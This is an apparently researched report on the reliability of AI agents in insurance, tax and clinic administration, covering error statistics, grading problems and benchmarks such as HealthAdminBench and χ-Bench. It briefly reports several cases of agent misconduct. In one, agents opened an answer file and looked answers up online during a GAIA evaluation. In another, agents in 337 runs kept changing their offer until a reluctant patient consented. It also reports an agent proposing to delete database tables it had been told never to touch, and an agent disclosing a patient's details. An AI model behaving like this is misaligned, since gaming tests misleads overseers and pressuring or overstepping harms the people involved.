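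The newest models in the tracker are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All came out between February and May 2026, so the results don't cover today's leading models. These four were clearly more accurate than earlier models, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA.

How far reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on the scale. The lowest-ranked agent on the tracker has an accuracy of 16.7% and a reliability score of 0.69, and the highest-ranked has 74.6% and 0.87. Accuracy differs far more between them, but a score that starts at 0.69 has little room to rise. The highest-ranked agent's shortfall from a perfect score is 70% smaller than the lowest-ranked agent's for accuracy and 58% smaller for reliability, so reliability lags much less on this measure. The lack of progress by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on GAIA does not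 depend on the scale.

A review on PREreview, a site where researchers comment on preprints, raises other objections. Equal weights suit few offices. For example, an office that pays claims should care more about harm than about variable running costs. If some of the metrics rise and fall together, the overall score also counts the same property twice. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) offers a way to avoid both problems by keeping the metrics separate and setting a minimum for each before testing begins. An office could do this without deciding how much each metric matters relative to the others.

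The reviewer also distrusts agents' ratings of their own confidence, with good reason. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) applied four of the metrics to five agents that reproduce the results of scientific papers. The agents succeeded in 93% of runs but reported an average confidence of 32%, and none did better than random guessing at telling its successes from its failures. An office that relied on such ratings would send staff a lot of correct work to check and still miss mistakes. The more accurate agents were also more consistent. With only five agents, this is weak evidence that reliability may improve somewhat as accuracy does.

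In *New Paper*, a blog post on an earlier version of the research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that unpredictable failures would stop mattering if they became rare enough. For high-stakes unsupervised work, they put that threshold at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. Few tests are large enough to show that an agent has reached it.

### How many cases a test needs

If an agent's true error rate is *q*, the chance that it handles *n* independent cases without an error is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *q* gives the upper 95% limit, the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test:

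*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If an agent completes n cases without an error, its error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that an error rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 cases without an error, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. A perfect score on the 26 airline tasks would leave an upper limit of 11% on the error rate.

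Each error in the sample increases the number of cases needed. The upper limit on the error rate is about 4.7/*n* after one error and 6.3/*n* after two, so an office needs about 475 or 630 cases, respectively, to show a rate below 1%. A good agent can also fail the test by chance. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5%, half of what the office would accept, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 cases without an error.

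The office also has to set the number of cases in advance. *Bellman Language Models* (2026), which applies the rule to conversations with an agent, notes that the 95% becomes approximate if a tester checks the count after every conversation. An office that kept testing until it saw 300 clean cases in a row would eventually approve even a poor agent.

Some failures are too rare to count this way. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) records eight failures in 100,000 runs of one model, which only narrows the true rate to between about 3 and 16 per 100,000. The paper's alternative is to measure the failure under conditions that make it more common and extrapolate back. The estimate becomes less certain the further it is extrapolated.

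The rule of three also assumes that cases are independent, which isn't true of common-cause errors, where one defect causes errors in many cases. Suppose an insurer occasionally changes the form on its website, and on those days the agent enters every date wrongly. A clinic tests 3,000 cases over ten working days and finds no errors. For this fault it has ten observations, not 3,000, and the upper 95% confidence limit on the share of days with the fault is 26%. Running 300 cases ten times each doesn't produce 3,000 independent cases either, because an agent that misreads a policy may misread it in all ten runs.

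Researchers also make the mistake of treating related results as independent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes calculating a margin of error from 370 tasks as if they were independent, although they came from only 46 code repositories, which made the margin too narrow. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) found similar clustering in counts of how often self-driving cars left autonomous mode during road tests. The variance of Waymo's monthly counts was about twice what independent events would produce, and Pony AI's was about three times. After allowing for this clustering, they could no longer distinguish an apparent improvement at Waymo from chance. They also warn that agents built on the same model tend to fail together, so their errors aren't independent either.

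The guarantee is also weaker if the mix of cases changes. Suppose an agent makes errors in 0.1% of simple cases and 5% of complicated ones. If 10% of the cases are complicated, the overall error rate is about 0.6%. If a rule change raises that share to 30%, the overall rate rises to about 1.6%, even though the agent is no worse at either kind. Reporting each kind separately would reveal this risk in advance, but showing an error rate below 1% would then take 300 cases without an error for each kind.

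Pan and colleagues say that evidence of reliability expires when the model, its reference documents or its tools change, at least for the parts of the work that the change affects. A small office whose supplier updates the model every few months may never collect 3,000 cases that still count.

### When the scoring is wrong

All of these calculations depend on the grader correctly telling success from failure. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. Accuracy was much higher on the clean tasks than on the full set. Most agents' confidence ratings also looked better, since an agent that is confident and right appears overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

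Scoring errors can also make an agent look more reliable than it is. Nadgir and colleagues examined CORE-Bench Hard, a set of 45 tasks that involve reproducing scientific results, and found 15 errors in the tasks and 20 tasks that allowed shortcuts. Many of these problems were hard to spot until agents became good enough to run into them. Princeton University's team found that its GAIA set-up had let agents open a file containing the correct answers, and that agents had also looked up answers online. The team has fixed both problems. It also corrected its formula for outcome consistency. The old formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, so four successes in five runs scored the same as three.

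The rarer real errors are, the more scoring errors distort the result. Suppose a grader wrongly fails 1% of correct cases and wrongly passes 20% of bad ones. If the agent's true error rate is 1%, the measured rate is 1.8%, and more than half of the recorded failures are false alarms. If the true rate is 0.1%, the measured rate is 1.1%, and 93% of the failures are false alarms. Staff can recheck the recorded failures, since there are few of them, but to find bad cases that passed, they also have to recheck a sample of the passes.

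When a language model grades the runs, someone has to compare its verdicts with those of experts. Rabanser and colleagues used GPT-4o to find violations and rate their severity, and they list human validation as future work. The useful measures are the share of real violations that the grader finds and the share of clean runs that it wrongly flags. A high rate of agreement with experts is not enough, because if 5% of runs contain a violation, a grader that passes every run agrees with the experts 95% of the time.

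Graders must also decide how to score a case that is mostly right. With partial credit, an agent that meets each of 20 requirements 95% of the time scores 95%, but if its errors are independent, it completes only 36% of cases without a mistake. All-or-nothing scoring is closer to what a patient or claimant experiences, but it treats a trivial slip like a serious one and doesn't show where the agent went wrong. All-or-nothing scoring can also be too lenient. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can earn full marks on τ-bench after processing a return that the customer never confirmed.

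Chatrath and colleagues avoid having to choose by recording each aspect of the work separately and defining in advance which combinations of results count as success. For the scan request, a clinic could record the codes, the documents and the patient's consent separately, and decide beforehand that a correctly held request also counts as success.

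## Experiments that make tasks longer

Testing whole cases shows how often an agent fails, but not whether its error rate per step rises as a case goes on. An office needs to know this before it uses results from short cases to predict results on long ones. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 investigated this by lengthening tasks and observing how the errors changed. None included a model released after March 2026, so their success rates probably understate what the best current models can do. How errors spread through a case may change more slowly than success rates.

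### Adding up numbers

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, September 2025) reports the most tightly controlled of these experiments. The researchers wanted to separate execution, meaning carrying out a plan, from planning. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total. Because the model was given each step and every fact it needed, any mistake was a mistake of execution. The turns were about equally hard, except that the conversation kept growing.

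The main tests used open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, which were instructed to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

Accuracy on individual turns fell as well. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even when that total was already wrong. An early mistake therefore didn't make every later turn count as wrong, and the decline meant that the models were making new mistakes more often.

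The drop in accuracy could have come from the length of the conversation or from the mistakes already in it. To tell the two apart, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy on turn 100. With an error-free history, the smaller models still did worse on turn 100 than on turn 1, so length alone does some harm. Three much larger models (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect on turn 100 when the history was error-free, but their accuracy dropped too as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because language models learn to continue a text with whatever is most likely to follow, and after a string of mistakes, that is often another mistake.

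This experiment is the best evidence that an agent's own mistakes can raise its later error rate. In ordinary runs, a hard case can cause both early and late errors. Here the researchers chose where to place the errors, so difficulty can't explain the result.

When Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, however, their accuracy on turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for a right answer instead of a likely continuation. The set-up also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approached each turn afresh. The experiment doesn't show which reason matters more. If the second does, an agent whose harness keeps all its old reasoning in context may be less protected from its earlier mistakes.

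Reasoning also let models do far more additions within a single turn. Without it, even the largest models could not reliably add up more than six numbers. With it, and at a success rate of at least 80%, GPT-5 handled 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5 made about one error per 10,000 additions. A 40-step case needs a rate of one error per 4,000 steps or lower to succeed 99% of the time. GPT-5's rate is low enough, but few steps in an insurance request are as simple as an addition. Over many turns, the share of error-free runs still fell for reasoning models.

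The researchers tried several remedies for models that don't reason. Asking a model to recheck its previous total on every turn helped some models early on, but the checks filled up the context and caused a sharper collapse later. Running the model several times and taking a majority vote barely helped. Showing the model only its last few turns worked much better, but this depends on an unusual feature of the task, since the latest total contains everything the model needs. In the scan request, a harness could drop old turns only if it first saved their facts elsewhere.

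### Edits that should cancel out

An agent that saves facts in a separate record may damage that record each time it rewrites it. Laban, Schnabel and Neville measured this damage in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (April 2026), using DELEGATE-52, a benchmark of 310 sets of real documents from 52 professional fields.

The method relies on round trips, which are pairs of edits that should cancel out. In one example from the accounting set, the model must split a non-profit's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge the files back into one in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original ledger, so the researchers can measure damage by comparing the two versions, without paying an expert to write the correct answer to every edit. They chained ten round trips, or 20 edits, and compared the document with the original after each round trip.

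Every edit took place in a new session with no memory of the earlier ones, so the effect that Sinha and colleagues found can't account for the results. Damage could pass from one edit to the next only through the document.

To compare versions, the researchers wrote a program for each field that extracts the document's contents and scores how much of their meaning remains. For a recipe, ingredients and steps count for 40% each and tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot. A 25% loss therefore refers to a drop in this weighted score, not to a quarter of the words being wrong.

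| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Score after 20 edits if the first loss had repeated at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.2% | 66.0% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 14.7% | under 1% |

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, written later by the same researchers, puts the loss for strong models at roughly 19–34% over 20 delegated iterations, a range that covers the five best of the 19 models. Progress had been fast, since the versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 in the table are only 16 months apart.

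Python code was an exception, with an average loss of less than 1%. Of the 19 models, 17 kept at least 98% of the content of Python files over 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, reached 98% in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models did better on repetitive, highly structured files than on ordinary prose, but structure alone didn't prevent losses. After a single round trip, GPT-5.2 averaged 95.6% on code and configuration files and 91.5% on structured records, the group closest to office work.

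For every model, at least 80% of the total loss came from a few round trips that each lowered the document's score by at least ten points. About 55% of GPT-5.4's runs included one or more of these serious failures, compared with 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. In the strongest models, the damage was mainly altered content. Missing content accounted for only about a quarter of the loss in the two Claude models. This makes the work harder to check, because a wrong amount in a ledger is harder to spot than a missing page.

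Losses slowed as the runs went on. In the first round trip, 13.9% of GPT-5.4's runs had a serious failure. At a constant rate, about 78% of runs would have had at least one by the tenth, but only 55% did. Some documents are easier than others, and the easy ones make up a growing share of those still undamaged, so the failure rate can fall without the model becoming more careful. Most documents also had fewer than ten pairs of edits, so the later round trips repeated earlier instructions. On a smaller sample of documents, GPT-5.4's final score was 87% when it repeated one pair of edits ten times and 67% when the edits varied. Losses never stopped, and after 100 edits GPT-5.4's score was down to 59%.

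Three further tests varied the conditions:

- GPT-5.4 finished with 91% on documents of about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) and 60% on documents of about 10,000.
- Removing irrelevant files from the context raised its final score from 71.5% to 77.8%.
- A basic harness with tools for handling files and running code lowered the scores of four OpenAI models by an average of six points.

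The last result deserves the most caution. In its later notes, Microsoft says this simple harness doesn't represent production systems, which can reduce the damage with verification loops and specialised tools. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human checking between steps. The benchmark measures whether content survives, not whether users completed their tasks or were satisfied. These points are fair, but Microsoft sells such systems, and its notes give no figures for how much they reduce the damage.

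No office splits and merges a ledger ten times in a row. The nearest equivalent in the scan request is a case file that the model rewrites at every stage. A clinic could avoid much of the risk from this rewriting by letting the agent add entries but not change old ones, and by keeping the original documents for comparison.

### Comparing short and long tasks

Adding numbers and reversing edits are artificial tasks. Khanal, Tao and Zhou used more natural ones in *Beyond pass@1* (April 2026). They wrote 396 tasks and sorted them by how long a person would need: up to five minutes (short), five to 30 minutes (medium), 30 minutes to two hours (long), and over two hours (very long). A third of the tasks involved software, a third web research and a third document processing. Ten open-weight models attempted every task three times in each of two harnesses, totaling 23,392 runs.

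In the simpler harness, average pass@1 fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 59.8% on medium ones and 50.5% on long ones, then rose to 52.1% on very long ones. Scores for the three best models (DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5) fell much less, from 93–94% on short tasks to 80–83% on very long ones.

The type of work mattered more than its length. With partial credit for unfinished tasks, the average score for software work fell from 0.90 on short tasks to 0.44 on very long ones, while the average for document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. The document tasks included merging spreadsheets with different date formats and finding contradictions between policies, so they resemble administrative work more than the software tasks do.

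The flat line is less encouraging for offices than it looks, because the long document tasks may have given agents few extra chances to make a mistake. In a pilot study, document tasks that would take a person 45 to 60 minutes took an agent only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for software tasks of the same human length. The document tasks also lacked most of what makes a real case long, such as waiting for other organisations to reply. Agents lost credit on short tasks too, with the average run losing about a quarter of it even on document tasks of five minutes or less.

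The second harness let agents write notes to themselves and showed them those notes on every turn. No model did better on long tasks with the notes, and six of the ten did worse. Agents had to use steps to write the notes, and the notes took up more and more of the context. The result is little evidence of how agents would do if the harness kept the case file for them.

### Did success fall faster than independent errors predict?

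Khanal and colleagues conclude that success rates fall faster as tasks get longer than they would if errors were independent. Their baseline assumes independent errors and treats a medium task as two short tasks in a row and a long task as four. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, so the baseline predicts success on 0.758⁴, or 33%, of long ones, but the model succeeded on only 22.2%. Their other example is Mistral Nemo, which succeeded on 12.1% of medium tasks when the baseline predicted 28.6%.

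Applying the same baseline to all ten models gives a different result. On medium tasks, six of the ten did worse than predicted, one of them by only about 0.2 percentage points. On long tasks, only Qwen3 30B and GLM-4.5 Air did worse than predicted. If a very long task counts as eight short ones, every model beat the prediction, most by a wide margin. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, was predicted to succeed on about 10% of very long tasks and succeeded on 54.5%.

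The multipliers of two and four are also low, since a one-hour task is 12 times as long as a five-minute one. A larger multiplier would make the baseline even easier to beat. The scores therefore don't support the claim that success falls faster than independent errors would predict.

They don't support the opposite claim either, because each length group contains different tasks, which was also Zhao's objection to METR's curve. As further evidence that errors lead to more errors, Khanal and colleagues note that the share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before the agent finished the first subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. But an agent that fails at the first subtask has had little time to accumulate errors, so the long tasks were probably harder from the start. The harness also stopped any run that used 120,000 input tokens, a limit that long tasks are more likely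 to reach.

### Adding subtasks to the same task

Researchers can avoid this problem by starting with a short task and extending it. Wang, Bai and colleagues did this in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) with HORIZON, a benchmark that covers websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms. They lengthened tasks either by inserting a necessary step, such as checking a file's permissions before changing it, or by joining several tasks into one. The main results came from two 2025 models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, and the study collected more than 3,100 runs in all.

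In all four settings, success fell gradually at first and then dropped sharply after a few additions. The drop came very early on websites and later in databases and operating systems. With the robot arms, Claude's success rate fell from 96.3% at the shortest length to 25.9%, 11.1% and 3.7% at the next three. For a constant error rate to explain the first fall, the second task length would have to be about 36 times the first. That ratio is imprecise, because the percentages are all multiples of 1/27, which suggests only about 27 attempts at each length. Still, independent errors alone probably don't explain so large a fall.

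However, the robot test is a poor guide to office work. The agent had to write its whole plan in advance, so it couldn't respond if something went wrong partway through, whereas an agent working on a scan request sees the result of each step before choosing the next.

Extending a task also changes its difficulty somewhat, because someone who does two jobs at once has to keep track of which facts belong to which. The choice of starting tasks may also exaggerate the first drop. For websites and operating systems, the researchers picked tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved in a trial run. Some of those successes were probably lucky, and the model would have failed a few of them on a second try even at their original length.

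Wang, Bai and colleagues also looked at why runs failed. A language model sorted the failures into seven categories, and on a sample of 40 failed runs its labels agreed well with those of a human expert. The researchers conclude that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer. The planning failures mostly involve breaking a goal into the wrong steps or doing steps in the wrong order. In the memory failures, either a fact drops out of the text that the model can see, or the fact is still there but the model stops acting on it. In one example, a user tells an agent never to touch the payments tables in a database, and the agent later proposes deleting part of them. The agent in the mobility scooter case may have made the same kind of mistake when it disclosed the patient's details.

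The evidence that these failures become more common as tasks get longer is weaker than the evidence that success falls. The main chart of failure types groups them by setting, not by task length, so it can't show whether they change with length. The researchers had also labelled both kinds of memory failure as mainly long-task problems when they defined the categories. Their conclusion is still plausible, since a longer task gives an agent more to plan and remember.

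### Does the error rate per step rise?

The four studies seem to disagree about this, partly because they lengthen different things.

| Study | What gets longer | Is difficulty held fixed? | What happens to the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | One conversation | Yes | Rises in models that don't reason, partly because of their own earlier errors |
| Laban and colleagues | A series of edits to one document | Mostly, but some edits repeat | Appears to fall |
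| Wang, Bai and colleagues | One task, by adding subtasks | Partly | Appears to rise sharply after a few additions |
| Khanal and colleagues | Human working time, across different tasks | No | Unclear |

Sinha and colleagues' finding that the error rate per step rises is the most secure, because only they scored every step separately. It is also the narrowest, since it covers one simple task, and reasoning removed the part of the rise caused by the model's own earlier errors. The apparent fall in DELEGATE-52 could come entirely from repeated edits and differences between documents, and the apparent rise in HORIZON could come from the extra work of coordinating subtasks. An office therefore has no general rule for adjusting the product formula up or down.

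The experiments show that an early error can cause later ones in two ways, which need different safeguards. First, an error that remains in the conversation can lead the model to make more. Reasoning seems to prevent this, and starting a new session for each stage of a case should too. Second, an error can be saved in the record that later sessions work from. DELEGATE-52 used a new session for every edit, and many of the models it tested reason before they answer, but documents still lost content. If the case file for the scan request wrongly lists all four documents as ready, a new session will start from that mistake.

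Short tests can mislead an office choosing between agents. In DELEGATE-52, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits, at 91.5% and 91.1%. After 20 edits, GPT-5 had fallen to 48.3% and Kimi K2.5 to 64.1%.

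## Benchmarks of insurance, tax and customer account work

An office choosing an agent needs tests that use complete cases like its own. Two 2026 benchmarks come close for US health insurance: HealthAdminBench (Bedi et al., April) and χ-Bench (Chen et al., May). The tests of tax returns and customer accounts involve shorter cases or fewer rules.

### Passing most checks but few cases

HealthAdminBench has 135 tasks: 60 prior authorizations, 60 denied claims and 15 orders for medical equipment. The agent works in simulated versions of a patient record system, two insurers' websites and a fax portal. Some tasks are small, such as finding out whether an eye appointment needs authorization. In one of the hardest, the agent must find a high-value denial, file an appeal with supporting documents and write up what it found.

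The researchers divided the tasks into 1,698 subtasks, each a requirement that a grader can check, such as entering the right diagnosis code. An agent completes a task only if it passes every subtask. GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's software for operating a computer, passed the most subtasks (82.8%) but completed 26.7% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's equivalent, passed 78.4% of subtasks but completed the most tasks (36.3%).

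GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both completed far more tasks than the product formula predicts. The average task has 12.6 subtasks. If GPT-5.4 had an independent 82.8% chance of passing each one, it would complete 0.828^12.6, or about 9%, of tasks, but it completed almost three times as many. The formula predicts about 5% for Claude Opus 4.6, which completed more than seven times as many.

Some of the gap comes from how the subtask score is averaged. Bedi and colleagues also publish pass rates for six kinds of subtask. Weighting these by the number of subtasks of each kind gives GPT-5.4 an overall rate of 85.6%, compared with the headline 82.8%, probably because the headline figure weights all tasks equally, whatever their length. With the higher rate, the formula predicts 14%, still about half of what GPT-5.4 achieved.

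Differences in task length explain more of it. Suppose half the tasks had five subtasks and half had 20. The average length would be about the same, but at 82.8% per subtask the formula would predict success on 39% of the short tasks and 2% of the long ones, or 21% overall. A formula that uses only the average length will therefore underestimate the success rate whenever lengths vary a lot.

Errors also cluster within tasks. For example, an agent that never reaches the insurer's website fails every check there. The published rates imply that GPT-5.4 missed about 245 subtasks across 99 failed tasks, or 2.5 per failed task, while Claude Opus 4.6 missed about 297 across 86, or 3.5 per failed task. An office choosing between them by subtask score would therefore pick GPT-5.4, even though it failed more tasks.

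*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, also concludes that success on subtasks doesn't reliably carry over to whole tasks. It adds, correctly, that failures compound nonlinearly as tasks get longer. This doesn't show that errors cause further errors, because multiplying the success rates of each step gives a nonlinear decline even when errors are independent.

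The two best agents had trouble with the same kinds of work:

| Kind of subtask | Number | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding information | 419 | 96.1% | 96.5% |
| Moving documents between systems | 149 | 94.3% | 92.3% |
| Filling in forms | 292 | 84.9% | 88.9% |
| Writing notes in the record | 515 | 84.4% | 74.3% |
| Applying clinical knowledge | 123 | 77.0% | 61.3% |
| Taking the final action | 200 | 66.2% | 70.7% |

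The last row covers final actions such as submitting a form, sending a fax or choosing what to do with a denied claim. Both agents failed about three in ten of these checks. Failures here are the most serious because these steps are the hardest to undo.

However, many of the other failures would do little harm. Writing notes is the largest category, and a note that leaves out one required detail fails the whole task, just as a fax to the wrong supplier does. The graders also check whether the agent opened particular tabs in the patient's record. The 36.3% figure therefore probably understates how often Claude Opus 4.6 reached the right outcome.

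### How the set-up changes the score

Claude Opus 4.6 has three different scores on these 135 tasks, depending on the software around it:

| Harness | What the agent sees | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own | Screenshots | 14.8% |
| Anthropic's | Screenshots | 36.3% |
| The researchers' own | A text list of the buttons and fields on the page | 51.9% |

The agent had the same general guidance in all three conditions. With screenshots, it has to work out where to click, while the text list lets it pick a button by name. Bedi and colleagues warn that real insurers' websites rarely provide such clean labels and often change their layout. An office whose agent has to use those websites can expect results closer to the screenshot scores, while an agent with direct access to the underlying data might do better.

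Agents also did better with the general guidance, which describes how each website works, than with a bare description of the task. For instance, the guidance tells the agent to download all the documents it needs before leaving the patient record system. The researchers wrote separate step-by-step instructions for individual tasks to check that the tasks were possible, and left runs with these instructions out of the main scores. According to Steel.dev's leaderboard for the benchmark of Bedi and colleagues, agents in the researchers' harness completed more than 90% of tasks with the step-by-step instructions.

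So the agents can carry out a long series of clicks when they know what to do, and most of their failures come from not knowing the procedure or misjudging the case. However, the step-by-step instructions give away some of the answers. In the feeding pump task, for example, they state that the medical evaluation is out of date and that the agent must not send the fax. An office that writes down its procedures in advance can't include the right decision for a case it hasn't seen.

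The scores above 90% also suggest that the language model grader rarely fails good work. People who checked a sample of its verdicts agreed with 93.3% of them. If the grader got the other one in 15 wrong, and its errors were independent, nearly a quarter of tasks would contain at least one wrong verdict, because it scores about four subtasks in the average task. Agents could hardly complete more than 90% of tasks if the grader failed good work that often. The people checking the sample also disagreed with each other about as often as they disagreed with the grader, so some of the disputed subtasks were probably hard to judge.

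Training on similar tasks may help as much as written instructions. The researchers trained Qwen 3.5, a smaller open model, on worked examples of 100 tasks and tested it on the other 35. Its completion rate rose from 17.1% to 40.0%, compared with 25.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 without the training. Qwen's improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but its lead over Claude is only five tasks and could be. Both results come from the same four simulated systems, so the training might not help on a website the model had never used.

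The most recent scores come from Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a document describing its tests of the models. According to Steel.dev, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both completed 51.9% of tasks, Claude Mythos Preview 47.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 45.2%. Anthropic used its own version of the benchmark, gave agents a file of instructions for each website, ran each model once, and had Claude Opus 4.8 grade the written work. It cautions that the results aren't directly comparable with the published ones. With 135 tasks, each score has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, so the ranking of these four models is uncertain.

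Claude Mythos 5 is a much stronger model than Claude Opus 4.6, but it completed exactly as many tasks as Opus 4.6 did with the text list. This may be a coincidence, or many of the remaining tasks may depend on conventions that an agent can't work out from the screen, however capable it is. Anthropic's September card for Claude Fable 5.1 lists two other healthcare tests but not this one.

### Insurance cases with a long rulebook

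Agents in χ-Bench use 87 software tools that act directly on 20 simulated programs, so they can't fail by missing the right button on a website. The work is difficult because of its rules and the number of roles, and every handoff from one role to the next is final. In 25 of the 75 cases, the agent works for a clinic and requests authorization. In another 25, it works for an insurer and reviews a request, sometimes acting as the nurse and then as the physician. The remaining 25 cover care management, in which the agent phones a high-risk patient, offers a support programme and writes a care plan.

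A run passes only if the simulator's records meet fixed requirements and a language model judge, Claude Opus 4.7, approves the reasoning. Chen and colleagues tested 30 combinations of model and harness, each with three attempts at every case. These four combinations scored best in the October 2026 version of their paper. The columns for the three kinds of case show pass@1.

| Model | Authorization requests | Insurer reviews | Care management | All cases, pass@1 | All cases, pass^3 |
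|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.7% | 41.3% | 24.0% | 28.0% | 18.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.0% | 34.7% | 20.0% | 26.2% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24.0% | 17.3% | 32.0% | 24.4% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29.3% | 32.0% | 1.3% | 20.9% | 9.3% |

The order of these four means little because the margin of error on the top score is almost nine points either way, and the judge is from the same family as three of the models. When the researchers rejudged the runs with GLM-5.2, a model from another company, Claude Opus 4.6's score dropped to 21.8% and GPT-5.5's stayed at 20.9%.

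Claude Opus 4.6 mostly failed on the same cases each time. Over three runs, it solved 14 of the 75 cases every time, 15 once or twice, and 46 never. Its pass@1 was 28.0%, and its pass^3, the share of cases solved in all three runs, was 18.7%. If every case were equally hard and the runs were independent, an agent with that pass@1 would have a pass^3 of about 2%.

Claude Opus 4.6's consistency differed sharply between the kinds of work in that average. It solved ten of the 25 insurer reviews every time, one some of the time and 14 never. In care management, it solved 12 of the 25 cases at least once but only one every time. The care management phone calls may have been much less predictable because a simulated patient's replies can change from run to run, while an insurer's file stays the same. An insurer could in principle find out which reviews its agent handles well and give it only those,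 but the care management results show no similar group of safe cases.

### Knowing when not to submit

Agents' success on authorization requests depended on how the case should end. Eight of the 25 cases were ready to submit, and agents passed 37.8% of runs on those. Twelve had gaps in their documents, and agents passed 1.6%. In the other five, the clinic needed more evidence from the doctor before it could make a formal request, and agents passed 2.2%. The eight ready cases accounted for more than nine in ten of all successful runs. The number of documents a request needed made little difference. Across all 30 combinations, agents passed 15.6% of runs on cases that needed no particular documents and 12.2% on cases that needed four or more.

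The scan request for the man with lung cancer, with its missing statement about treatment, belongs to the group with a 1.6% pass rate.

Insurer reviews show the same pattern. Averaged over the cases of each type, agents passed about 31% of runs when the right decision was to approve, 17% when it was to deny, and 3% when it was to pause the case and ask for more information. The averages don't show how the agents failed. A wrong approval, a wrong denial and an unfinished review all count as failures, although they would affect the patient and the insurer very differently.

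The length of the rules mattered more for insurers than the number of documents did for clinics. Agents passed 28.1% of runs on reviews with up to five clinical criteria, 19.1% with six to nine, and 5.9% with ten or more. This decline is consistent with mistakes compounding across criteria. But the longer reviews also involve complicated surgery and patients with several illnesses, so each criterion may be harder to apply.

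Chen and colleagues sorted the 5,886 failed runs by cause, using fixed rules and Claude Opus 4.7:

- In 35.4%, the agent saw the relevant facts but made the wrong clinical or procedural judgement.
- In 23.3%, it left out a required step, such as the final submission.
- In 15.6%, it ran out of time, went round in circles or refused to act.
- In 13.2%, it misread the text of a policy.
- In 10.7%, it used a tool wrongly.

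Faults in the test software account for another 1.0% and invented facts for 0.8%, so better fact-checking alone would fix very little. Giving agents the rules is also not enough, because on average they opened only 29.3% of the policies that the reference solution relied on.

Removing the procedural part of the handbook cut GPT-5.5's score on insurer reviews from 32.0% to 17.3%, but more rules can also lower scores. On authorization requests, removing both the procedures and the medical library gave a slightly better score than removing only one. The researchers say that with one part left, the agent kept checking and refused to submit when it was unsure, whereas with neither it submitted. A more decisive agent scores better on cases that are ready to submit, but in a real clinic it might also send off more requests that aren't.

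Care management scores need particular caution because the scoring conflicts with the rules the agents are supposed to follow. In 15 of the 25 cases, the patient refuses at first. To pass, the agent has to win the patient's consent without applying pressure, and a run in which it accepts the refusal and closes the case counts as a failure. But when Chen and colleagues analyse one of these runs, they criticise the agent for persisting, citing a protocol that treats a clear refusal as final after limited clarification. They found 337 runs in which an agent kept changing its offer until a reluctant patient said yes. An office that cares about consent might therefore prefer an agent that accepts refusals, even though it would fail these cases.

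### Twenty-five cases in one session

In a further experiment, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 all 25 cases of one kind at once and told them to finish the whole queue. The average score across both agents and all three kinds of case was 3.8%. The fair comparison is with the 22.7% that the same two agents averaged when working on one case at a time. The paper's abstract instead compares the 3.8% with the 28.0% scored by Claude Opus 4.6, which wasn't part of this experiment.

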